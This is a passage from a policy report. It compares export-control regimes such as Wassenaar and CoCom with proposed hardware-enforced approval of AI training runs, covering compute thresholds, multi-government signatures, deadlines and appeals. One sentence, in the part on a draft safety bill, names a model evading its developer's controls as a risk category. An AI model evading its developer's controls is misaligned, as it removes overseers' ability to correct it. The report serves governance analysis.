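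The CoCom veto probably could not have survived the change in membership anyway. CoCom's members had mostly agreed on who the adversary was. If Russia had been given a veto, it could have blocked any Western sale it disliked, and Western governments could have done the same to Russian exports.

### Admitting and removing members

New members of the Wassenaar Arrangement need the consent of every existing member, so governments can bargain over admission as they once bargained over exports. The United States wanted Russia to limit its arms trade with Iran before it would support Russia's entry, and in June 1995 Russia promised not to sign new arms contracts with Iran. The condition addressed a danger that the new organisation was supposed to reduce. But the United States lost much of its leverage once Russia joined, and Russia renounced the promise in 2000 and remained a member.

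Cyprus is the only EU country outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Türkiye, which does not recognise the Cypriot government, has reportedly blocked its admission. If so, the reason has more to do with the division of the island than with the quality of Cyprus's export controls. India joined more easily, in December 2017, because China, its main opponent in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had no vote.

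Membership applications were still pending in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The statement did not name the applicants or explain the delay, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether members were still assessing the applicants' export controls or one government was blocking their admission for another reason.

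Removing a member is harder still. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* (2024) explains that the Arrangement has no expulsion procedure and that any attempt would need the consent of all 42 members, so Russia would have to agree to its own removal. Some other governments might also object, leaving the rest to form what CSIS calls a "minus several" organisation.

### Russia and the control lists after 2022

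Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it has used Wassenaar's consensus rule to block new controls on dual-use technology. According to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025), members could not agree to list quantum technology, advanced chipmaking tools and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). Members keep their discussions confidential, so the date of each objection is not public. In a January factsheet, the European Commission (2024) said only that "certain members" were blocking decisions.

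Some updates to the Wassenaar control lists have passed despite Russia's obstruction. In December 2024 the Arrangement announced new controls on suborbital spacecraft and on technology for producing metal powders used in additive manufacturing. A year later it updated entries for lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment. Members also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that they no longer considered militarily significant. Even before the war, adding a technology could take up to three years, so Russia is not responsible for every delay.

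CSIS reports that Russia wants to ensure the Arrangement is "not directed against it" and to block proposals that could harm its economic or security interests. That concern has some basis, because many of the governments proposing new controls are arming Ukraine. But if Russia would have accepted the same technical entry before the war, it is objecting because of its relations with those governments, not because of the item's danger. That would be politicization in the sense used here, though outsiders cannot confirm it without seeing how Russia explained its position.

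Russia joined the consensus on nuclear list changes in the Nuclear Suppliers Group during the same war, which makes this explanation more plausible. A Russian government that wants to remain one of a few nuclear powers benefits when other countries find it harder to build nuclear weapons. It gains much less from helping Western governments restrict chipmaking tools, especially when those governments already refuse to sell the tools to Russia.

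The missing entries mattered mainly for trade with other countries. Governments that rely on Wassenaar's lists had no common description of the new items to copy, so buyers could more easily find a supplier in a country that did not control them. Western components have continued to reach Russia's weapons industry through intermediaries in China, the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye and elsewhere, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). Türkiye belongs to the Arrangement, so common lists do not guarantee careful licensing.

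### Controls outside the Arrangement

In 2024 several governments, including France, the United Kingdom, Canada, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, introduced or expanded national controls on chip technology, quantum computing or both without waiting for consensus. The Netherlands and Japan had already restricted exports of semiconductor technology in early 2023 after consulting closely with Washington, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute on arms and conflict.

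The American rule of September 2024 gave other countries a reason to match its controls. *Commerce levies controls on quantum, semiconductor tech, with new exception for partners* (Fortnam, 2024) reports that the rule imposed new licence requirements on quantum, chipmaking and additive manufacturing technology, but exempted exports to countries with comparable controls. CSIS counted 11 eligible countries, nine of them in Europe, and 24 controlled technologies. A country might qualify for only some of these technologies.

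This exception applies item by item and needs no vote, so Russia cannot block it. But BIS decides whether another government's rules are equivalent. A country could copy the technical text and still wait for recognition while Washington negotiated with it over an unrelated issue. Publishing a clear standard for equivalence would make such a delay easier to detect.

EU governments had a further problem because goods move freely between their countries. A company in a country with strict controls could sell a machine to a company in another EU country, and the buyer could then export it without a licence. EU law lets one member state apply controls from another's national list. The European Commission published a new compilation of those lists in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). But governments do not have to use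 this power, so the gap can remain.

A common EU list would close these gaps, but the Commission said it lacked authority to create most controls independently of the international groups. EU member states belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the EU itself does not. In May 2024, ministers asked for work on a law that would let member states adopt Wassenaar controls that Russia had blocked, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024).

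In the memorandum for its 2025 list update, the European Commission (2025) argued that its existing powers allowed it to include items that EU governments had committed to control as Wassenaar members, even if the Arrangement had not yet added them to its own list. Russia could still block changes to the Wassenaar list, but it could not stop other members from committing to control an item themselves.

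The Commission adopted the update on 8 September 2025. It covered quantum computers, specialised equipment for cooling and testing their components, and machines that deposit thin layers of material on chips, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list* (2025). The European Parliament and EU governments had two months to object, and the list took effect in mid-November. Britain added closely matching entries on 16 December.

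A second update, in 2026, included more chipmaking equipment, such as tools for inspecting the masks used to print the most advanced chips, and again drew on commitments EU governments had made within the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The list took effect on 20 November, according to the trade software company AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). The Commission had meanwhile asked, in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), to keep its power to amend the list for another five years.

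### Like-minded coalitions and bloc politics

Supporters of smaller coalitions argue that governments with similar security concerns can decide faster and share more sensitive information. Experts cited by CSIS suggest a group modelled on the G7 that would also include important technology suppliers such as South Korea and the Netherlands. Such a group could control an item without Russia's agreement. It would work best for technologies that only a few countries can supply, such as the most advanced chipmaking equipment.

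A coalition cannot do much about suppliers outside it. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight. When Norway introduced its own controls in 2024, it said their effectiveness depended on as many countries as possible adopting the same ones. Even American allies may keep selling, as Britain, Italy and Japan did during the failed pipe embargo because they saw no sufficient reason to stop.

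Critics also see these coalitions as a return to Cold War blocs. European governments worry that China would treat a group openly directed at it as a provocation and retaliate against their trade. They also worry about commercial fairness, as CoCom members did. Although the Dutch government cooperated with Washington on restricting sales by ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, the United States extended its controls in October 2023 to two older generations of equipment that only ASML makes. Washington could point to the military value of the chips the machines make, but a Dutch company bore much of the cost of another country's decision.

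The charge of bloc politics is partly right, because governments choose these partners for political alignment as well as technical rules. A coalition that forms because Russia blocked a larger one is also bound to look like a response to Russia. But alignment can also be evidence about risk. A government at war with a neighbour, or one that lets sanctioned buyers trade through its ports, is less likely to enforce a control on military technology.

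The American licence exception is in principle more open than CoCom was, because countries qualify through their export controls and not by joining an alliance. But all the countries CSIS counted in 2024 were close American partners. India, which belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and has close ties to both Washington and Moscow, would be a harder test. If India adopted equivalent controls and enforced them well but still could not qualify, it would be difficult to argue that the exception depends on the quality of a country's controls.

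Leaving the Wassenaar Arrangement altogether would also have drawbacks, because many countries base their national laws on its lists and its members still agree on routine changes. For now, the governments behind the new controls are keeping the Arrangement for items on which Russia will agree and using national or EU rules for the rest. This limits the damage from a veto, but exporters must follow lists that only partly overlap, and countries outside the coalition have had no say in the newest entries.

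## How AI workload approval would work and which licensing problems it would share

CoCom's members could block the sale of a computer to Moscow, but after a sale they had little control over how the buyer used it. Workload approval would control the computing itself, so a company might own thousands of AI chips and still need permission to start a large job. No government has built such a system, so the process described here combines parts of several proposals.

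### From declaration to signature

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 5,000 Nvidia H200 chips for 120 days. It first tells the approving body which chips it will use, for how long, how many operations they will perform and what kind of model it expects to produce. The body checks this declaration against its rules. Some checks are simple arithmetic. At 40% of their top speed, the chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the developer would need to explain a declared figure of a tenth of that. Deciding whether the finished model could help someone build a weapon is much harder and requires judgement.

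If the body approves the job, it issues a digital signature, computed from the text of the permission with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design in which thousands of small security blocks on each chip hold the public key. Each block keeps essential circuits switched off until it has verified a permission. The blocks also generate random numbers, which stop an owner from reusing an old permission. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100.

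Inspectors would still need to confirm that the developer ran the job it declared. They could repeat part of the job and compare the results, then check whether the chips' unexplained hours add up to enough time for a prohibited run. To do this without exposing the developer's secrets, they would need a data centre that every party trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

A valid signature proves only that the approving body gave permission. A chip would accept that permission whether officials had granted it after a careful safety review or traded it for soybean purchases. Better hardware would make the body's decisions more binding without making them fairer.

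The proposals contain much more about the hardware than about the people who would make these decisions. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. In four of them an authority approves training runs in advance, and several include permissions that chips can check offline. The paper assesses only technical feasibility and leaves open who would run the system and how its members would settle disputes. Export licensing has a long record on both questions.

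### Four forms of permission

A permission can cover more than one job. The proposals suggest four main forms, which differ in how much the approving body decides and how much it must know about the developer's work.

| Form | What the approving body decides | What it must see of the algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Workload approval | Whether a particular job may run | Little for a size limit. For a safety judgement, the model's design and training method, and perhaps its code |
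| Operating licence | Whether certain chips may perform restricted work until a set date | Little, if the restriction concerns only the size of jobs |
| Offline licensing with a computing budget | How many operations a chip may perform before it needs a new permission | Nothing beyond the number of operations |
| List of permitted functions | Which kinds of job need no individual decision | The program once, or nothing if the hardware itself limits what the chips can do |

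Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose the most developed design for operating licences in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could require an unexpired licence for any job above a certain size. Depending on how governments set up the system, either the chip's owner or a group of states acting jointly could write the rules. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

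A computing budget requires a meter that the owner cannot alter. The H100 already counts its operations, but owners can access the counters through the chip's built-in software. Ansari rates tamper-resistant metering as needing research and development, the third of four readiness levels, because it is plausible but has no working prototype. One estimate Ansari cites is that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely. If work started at the end of 2026, they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

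Some lists of permitted functions could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections within the group but very slow connections to the outside. The group could answer users' questions with an existing model but could not efficiently join a larger training run. This would probably require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. Software can also classify jobs by signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that one such system identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested these methods against users who disguise their jobs. Even with honest users, a system with that accuracy would misclassify about 50,000 of every million jobs.

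The quickest way for governments to start workload approval would be to place inspectors in data centres, which requires no special chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a combination of inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeated jobs technically sufficient for known facilities, because an operator can shut off the electricity as a last resort. But this version relies more on people, whom governments and companies can pressure.

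The forms of approval that reveal least about a developer's work also give officials the least discretion. A computing budget is the same for a medical model and a weapons model of equal size, so officials have little opportunity to favour one developer, but also no way to stop the more dangerous job. A safety review could distinguish between the two models, but only if reviewers saw material that competitors would want. CoCom's members suspected one another of passing on details of rivals' sales. An AI developer might lose more from such a leak, since its training methods may be its main advantage.

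### How large a job must be to need permission

Under most proposals, whether a job is controlled depends on how much computing it uses. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer this to testing models for dangerous abilities, because tests can miss dangers nobody anticipated. The European Union already imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but Ansari points out that it has no independent technical way to verify the figures developers report.

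Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare specify thresholds: the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, a draft treaty against superintelligence by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table applies their limits on total training compute to the example run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Proposal | Licensing or monitoring above | Prohibition above | Result for the example run |
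|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty against superintelligence | 10²² (monitoring) | 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None specified | 10²⁵ | Prohibited |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ (licensing) | 10²⁷ | Needs a licence |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ (licensing) | 10²⁷ | Needs a licence |

If the developer stopped after 55 days, the run would use about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues would then allow it, and its total would be too low to require permission under the two licensing proposals. The draft treaty would still prohibit it. Crossing 10²⁵ operations would suddenly change the developer's legal position without a sudden change in the danger from the model.

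The two licensing proposals also regulate how fast a group of chips can compute, so the shorter run would probably still need review. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence above 10¹⁷ operations a second, roughly the top speed of 100 H200s, and *Keep the Future Human* sets the limit ten times higher. At that higher limit, or about 1,000 chips, the developer would need 600 days to finish the original run. Speed limits therefore stop a developer from avoiding review by splitting a large project into short runs on the same machines.

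Developers can also improve a finished model through further training, known as post-training. The draft treaty prohibits post-training that uses more than 10²³ operations. *A Narrow Path* instead requires a licence for changes that make a model more capable, whatever their size. Officials would have to judge what counts as an improvement, so they would have more discretion than under a numerical limit.

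No threshold would stay suitable for long. Ansari reports that the computing used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer whose training runs had just reached 10²⁵ operations would reach 10²⁷ in a little over three years. Better algorithms also let developers build equally capable models with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The approving body would therefore hear commercial arguments for raising the threshold and safety arguments for lowering it.

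Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise the threshold regularly, using broad tests of what models can do with a given amount of computing. They would add a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Setting the size of that margin would involve judgement, and every developer near the threshold would have an interest in the result.

### A licence that depends on the customer

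The United States already requires one licence that depends on whom a chip computes for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies even outside China, according to BIS guidance (2026), but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from someone else's data centre.

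The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that gap from 19 November 2026. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in Macau or in any country under a US arms embargo, including China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. BIS reviews applications case by case. It says that without the rule, advanced models could help these countries develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

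According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which BIS also uses to rate individual chips. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one if they operate as a unified whole.

The rule also covers a change of customer after the chips have arrived. A data centre in Norway that bought 5,000 H200s to serve European companies would need a licence to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese company, even though no chip had moved. The rule resembles workload approval in this respect, but BIS approves the supply of computing to the customer and does not review each job. The limit also measures the capacity a customer can use, not the total work it does, so a Chinese company could rent 750 H200s for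 a year and perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations without reaching the limit. The draft treaty would prohibit a training run of that size.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt. BIS says they do not pose the same threat. The exemption works like a list of permitted functions, but BIS cannot easily verify compliance from the customer's identity, because a company could use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night.

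A separate part of the rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the suppliers file reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. That threat might improve enforcement, but it could also turn a disagreement about who is using a data centre into a trade dispute.

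The rule took effect as soon as BIS published it, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres already supplying significant computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced.

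### Licensing problems at each stage

The export licensing record can help identify where politics might enter workload approval, but not how often, because most of the evidence comes from famous cases. It can still support predictions specific enough to test.

The approving body would first have to decide who may apply. Diplomatic disputes have kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and reportedly kept Cyprus out of the Wassenaar Arrangement, so a developer's eligibility could come to depend on its government's relations with other members. Nationality can matter for security, because a government may be able to force a company to hand over a model. But if developers with similar safety records gained access at similar rates whatever their nationality, even while their governments were in dispute, that would suggest diplomatic relations were not affecting eligibility.

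The criteria could come to reflect what powerful companies already make or plan to make. The performance limits in the January 2026 rule on AI chips for China closely matched two existing products, and a leading AI developer would benefit in the same way from a threshold just above its next training run. Governments could also influence the criteria by deciding who drafts them. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

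The procedure for revising thresholds could also be a problem. Al Ramiah and colleagues name the Wassenaar Arrangement as one of their models, but its consensus rule has let Russia block new controls. The prediction about criteria would be less plausible if thresholds changed soon after published tests revealed new risks and sometimes restricted the most powerful members' own projects.

Officials could probably put even more pressure on applicants by delaying decisions than they can in export licensing. At the pace Ansari reports, the largest training runs grow by about 40% in three months, so a developer kept waiting that long would fall behind even if its application were never refused. Similar waiting times for similar jobs, with no sudden approvals after meetings between executives and ministers, would be evidence against this prediction.

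The approving body might also attach conditions unrelated to safety. The United States linked chip exports to a 25% tariff on sales to China and reportedly to investment by the UAE. The body could ask a developer to buy a member country's chips or build a data centre there. This prediction would be wrong if nearly every condition concerned something a chip or inspector could check about the job, such as its size, its safety tests or where the developer may send the finished model.

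GAO found that BIS had sometimes removed agreed license conditions without consulting the other departments. Chips could also prevent this by enforcing each condition and requiring a new signature from every department that had agreed to it before it could be changed.

Governments would be most tempted to exempt military and intelligence work, which they would be reluctant to declare to rivals. They might also seek exceptions for a strategic partner, as the United States did for India in 2008. An exemption for a type of job, like the one for recommender systems, is safer than one for a named country, although officials can write it to suit a favoured company. Favouritism would be less of a concern if applicants the drafters did not have in mind, including some from unpopular countries, later used the exemption without difficulty.

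Renewal would give governments regular chances to renegotiate. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might stop working unless its owner installed a software update, perhaps every three months, an interval the approving body could change. Frequent updates help fix security flaws and let the rules keep up with new risks. But if members had to agree on each update, they could demand something in return four times a year. The United States and China have already extended suspensions of trade restrictions in matching two-month periods. If renewals continued routinely through a serious trade dispute, that would be good evidence that approval was working differently from export licensing.

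None of these observations would be conclusive alone. Secret intelligence and missing applications would complicate the comparisons, as they do in export licensing, and outsiders could not make the comparisons at all if the body kept its decisions secret.

### How workload approval would differ from licensing

The number of decisions would depend heavily on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. The draft treaty would start monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s. If all the chips worked in groups of that size and started a new job every week, their owners would submit about 66 million declarations a year, more than 2,000 times the number of applications BIS handles. If the chips instead worked in groups of 5,000 on four-month jobs, their owners would submit about 12,000 a year.

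Officials could not study 66 million declarations, so computers would have to approve most of them. This would make favouritism less likely in ordinary cases, because a program that checks whether a job exceeds 10²⁵ operations does not use information about who owns the company. But automation would also make control of the rules more valuable, because changing one number could affect millions of jobs at once while each decision still followed the published rule. Officials would decide the cases that computers could not resolve, which would probably include the largest and most politically important runs.

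The power to withdraw permission quickly would probably make politicization more likely. An American official who regrets a chip sale cannot make the chips stop working, but an approving body might be able to stop a rival's data centres during a trade dispute. This threat would grow as hospitals, banks and government offices came to depend on AI.

Offline licensing would soften the threat of withdrawal, because a chip with a month's computing budget left could keep working while governments negotiated. Quick withdrawal also helps safety, since officials can correct a bad approval before the job is finished and might therefore feel less need to refuse uncertain cases. Even so, the power to cause immediate economic damage is useful in negotiations unrelated to AI.

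CoCom's members were allies, but a body that approved AI workloads worldwide would probably include both the United States and China. Petrie and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to find an institution that all major powers would trust, which is one reason they propose checking compliance through hardware. They also suggest that large new training runs might need approval from several states.

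If rival countries sat on the approval body, secret favours would be less likely because rivals would examine each other's applications closely. But members would be more likely to refuse applications on diplomatic grounds, especially if each had a veto. Two powerful members might also approve each other's dangerous runs because both wanted to proceed, and neither would then have a reason to expose the bargain, even though other countries shared the risk.

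The body might also control the only legal way to run a large job. Officials could then no longer argue, as they have with chip sales to China, that a refusal would send the business elsewhere, and commercial pressure to approve dangerous jobs might weaken. But a developer with no alternative would accept almost any terms for permission, so the body would have more power to demand money, investment or political favours.

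That power would be less complete if more chips remained outside the system. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips may have no identifiable owner. They also find that satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 5,000 chips in the example run would use only about half as much electricity. If the approving body refused the run for political reasons, the developer might be able to carry it out in secret, with no safety conditions.

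## Fixed rules, shared signatures and outside review as limits on political decisions

Keeping politics out of workload approval would give developers less reason to hide their chips. One way is to leave officials fewer decisions. A chip can enforce a fixed rule, such as a limit on the size of training runs, without anyone having to approve each run.

### What a uniform rule prevents

Petrie and colleagues argue that rulesets for AI chips would generally be the same for every chip owner, so whoever controlled them could not easily exert arbitrary power over one target. For example, if every AI chip refused to take part in a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, a government that wanted to punish one company could not stop that company's smaller runs without changing the rule for everybody, including companies in its own country. An operating licence gives less protection, because an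 authority can decline to renew one company's licence while renewing its competitors' licences.

The drawback is that a chip can only enforce rules about things it can measure. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a job that searches a computer system for security flaws. The chip cannot detect whether the owner wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, but an official who knew the customer might.

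American legislators face a similar choice about when the government may block a finished AI model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that the AI company Anthropic confirmed in October 2026 that it had drafted a bill with a fixed test. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

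An official could not easily use that test against a developer who had merely annoyed the president, but the test would also not cover a model that made chemical weapons easy to build. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic proposed the test and would be subject to it, which is a reason to examine the wording closely.

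### Who writes and revises the rules

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules can easily exert great power over how people use the chips. A rule that applies to everyone can still favour some of them. If one company had just finished a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations and its rival planned to start one of the same size next month, a limit of 10²⁶ adopted today would bind both equally, but only the first would already have a model trained above the limit. A government whose companies were ahead could propose such a limit for sincere safety reasons and still benefit from it.

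In the original version of the hardware proposal, the ruleset would also have restricted the rule-makers by limiting future rulesets, for example by forbidding any update that made chips report on their owners. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible at first, because engineers would have to define every forbidden change precisely and build the definition into software that nobody could later correct. They also doubt that people with the power to set the rules would accept such limits.

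One proposal is to require several major states to approve every rule. A fixed rule therefore moves the political argument from individual AI workloads to the rulebook. This is an improvement because outsiders can watch a few public rule changes more easily than thousands of confidential decisions.

Timing rules could reduce opportunities for favouritism. For example, the approving body might have to announce any relaxation of a threshold six months ahead, so that members could not grant one overnight as part of a trade deal. It could tighten a threshold immediately if tests revealed a new danger, but the change would lapse after 90 days unless members confirmed it. This would create a security risk, because a necessary restriction might lapse if one government held out for a concession.

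Petrie and colleagues also propose a "baseline ruleset", which they compare to a bill of rights. Chips would fall back on it when a licence expired, and it would always allow some computing, such as work on small groups of chips or the use of particular models with approved safeguards. A government that lost its training permission in a diplomatic dispute could still keep its hospitals' AI systems running. But officials could not reliably force owners to update the baseline, so they might be unable to close a loophole or withdraw approval from a model later found to be dangerous.

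### How many governments should have to sign

For decisions that need human judgement, governments could share the power to approve a job. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that would require a licence signed by any one of several governments, by a majority of them, or by all of them. Requiring more signatures would make wrongful approvals less likely but wrongful refusals more likely.

In a hypothetical case, five governments each hold a signing key, and each independently refuses a sound job for political reasons an assumed 10% of the time. If a job needs all five signatures, the rule blocks 41% of sound jobs, because all five governments sign only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. If three signatures are enough, a sound job is blocked only when at least three governments refuse, which happens about 0.9% of the time.

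Suppose each government also wrongly clears 10% of dangerous jobs, perhaps as a favour to an ally. All five would clear the same dangerous job in 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, of cases, and at least three would in about 0.9%.

| Signatures needed | Sound jobs blocked | Dangerous jobs cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 0.001% | 41% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 8% | 0.05% |
| All five | 41% | 0.001% |

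The best rule depends on how common dangerous jobs are and how much harm one could do. If 100 of every 10,000 applications were dangerous, requiring four signatures instead of three would block about 720 more sound jobs and stop, on average, 0.8 more dangerous ones. Requiring a fifth signature would block about 3,250 more sound jobs per 10,000 applications and stop one more dangerous job in about every 220,000. Governments might still require the fifth signature if a single mistake could kill millions of people, but probably not if the likely harm were a costly cyberattack.

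Unanimity becomes much harder to sustain as membership grows. In a body with 42 members, the size of the Wassenaar Arrangement, 34% of sound jobs would be blocked if each member refused 1% of them. Allowing a job to proceed despite one or two objections would reduce that to about 0.9%. This rule would also have prevented a single government from causing the kind of deadlock that has troubled the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

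These figures assume that each government decides independently, but allies often vote together. If three of the five governments always voted together, their shared vote would decide every case under the three-signature rule, and both error rates would rise from 0.9% to 10%. Under the unanimity rule, the five governments would act like three independent voters. They would block 27% of sound jobs and clear 0.1% of dangerous ones, a hundred times the rate for five independent voters.

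Political refusals would not be random across applicants either. A government that refuses 10% of sound jobs might approve everything from its friends and refuse everything from a rival that submits a tenth of the applications. If three governments had the same rival, the three-signature rule would shut that country out. Governments that distrust one another can also make the same mistake if they all rely on one flawed safety test.

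The approving body could require signatures from different alliances, plus one from a country outside them. This would make it harder for allies to approve one another's dangerous projects, but it would give each alliance a veto. Separate technical reviews would help catch shared mistakes, though each additional reviewer would expose the developer's secrets to more people.

### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

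Any approval system with human reviewers needs a rule for what happens when they do not answer. If silence counts as refusal, officials can block a job without defending the decision, but if it counts as approval, a dangerous job may run because there were too few reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found the second weakness in a proposed framework for testing American AI models before release. Developers could release a model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on the evaluators' capacity to keep up.

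A missed deadline could instead release part of the computing budget. In the earlier example of a 120-day training run on 5,000 chips, the developer might receive permission for the first ten days, or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, while a more senior panel took over the case. The developer would lose less time, and officials could still stop the run before it produced the full-sized model. This would be unsafe if the smaller model was already dangerous, so the highest-risk jobs would probably need to be refused by default.

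Written reasons help only if the rules limit which reasons count. American licensing officials must explain a refusal, but they may cite foreign policy. An approving body could publish a closed list of safety grounds and require each refusing government to name one and give evidence for it. A government could still invent a safety reason, but it would have to apply the same reason to a similar job from an ally.

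The American government's treatment of AI models in 2026 shows why developers want this. An executive order on 2 June stated that its provisions did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Ten days later Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, reports that members of both parties asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluations, review process and criteria.

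LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, said the security flaw behind the controls might have justified them, but criticised the government for relying on ad hoc powers with no due process for the company. In August, senators were still asking which officials made decisions about models and whether independent experts could take part (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). By mid-October, the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

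Publishing detailed reasons for a refusal can create a security problem. If officials explain exactly how a model could break into a power grid, they help anyone who wants to do it, and if they reveal how they detected a disguised job, the next developer will disguise it better. The body could publish the ground for each refusal and give the technical evidence only to the applicant and a review panel with security clearance. The public would then have to trust the panel's judgment of the evidence.

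Published totals would let outsiders look for patterns without seeing individual files. The most useful figures would be approvals, refusals and waiting times by applicant's country, and each government's refusal rate. Petrie and colleagues add that authorities could use the hardware to prove which licences they had issued, though it would be harder to prove that they had not issued one. Small totals could reveal secrets. If a country submitted only two large jobs in a quarter, a rival might infer when that country's main AI laboratory had started a new model. Publishing figures a year late would reduce this risk but would also leave a biased policy in place for longer.

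The body should also have no financial reason to approve a job. Members could fund it through fixed contributions, or applicants could pay the same fee whether they succeeded or not. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's draft bill similarly let AI companies pay private evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But an evaluator that wants to work for the same company next year still has a reason to be agreeable, so the approving body should choose the evaluator. A fixed budget that does not grow with the number of applications weakens security, because overworked reviewers miss things. Fees that do not depend on the result would help, because they would bring in more money as applications increased.

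An appeal can correct an unfair refusal, and the possibility of an appeal may discourage officials from refusing unfairly. The legal study *Governing AI R&D* (2025) concludes that approval regulation may raise questions of procedural due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes away liberty or property. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, would have given developers much more protection than applicants get in export licensing, where courts have little role. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a developer could seek a fast hearing to contest an emergency order, the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to a federal court.

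The bill would also have made this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict an advanced model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have stopped them from avoiding the hearing by using another power, as critics say Commerce did in June. But if a judge wrongly overturned an order, the government would have had no other way to restrict the model on those grounds.

Appeals also tend to favour approval, because only refused applicants will complain. People whom a dangerous model might harm would not know that the job existed. A fairer system would let a dissenting government or an inspector appeal against an approval too. It would also keep refusals in force during an appeal, because a court can let a training run start late more easily than it can undo a finished one.

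### The AI OVERWATCH Act

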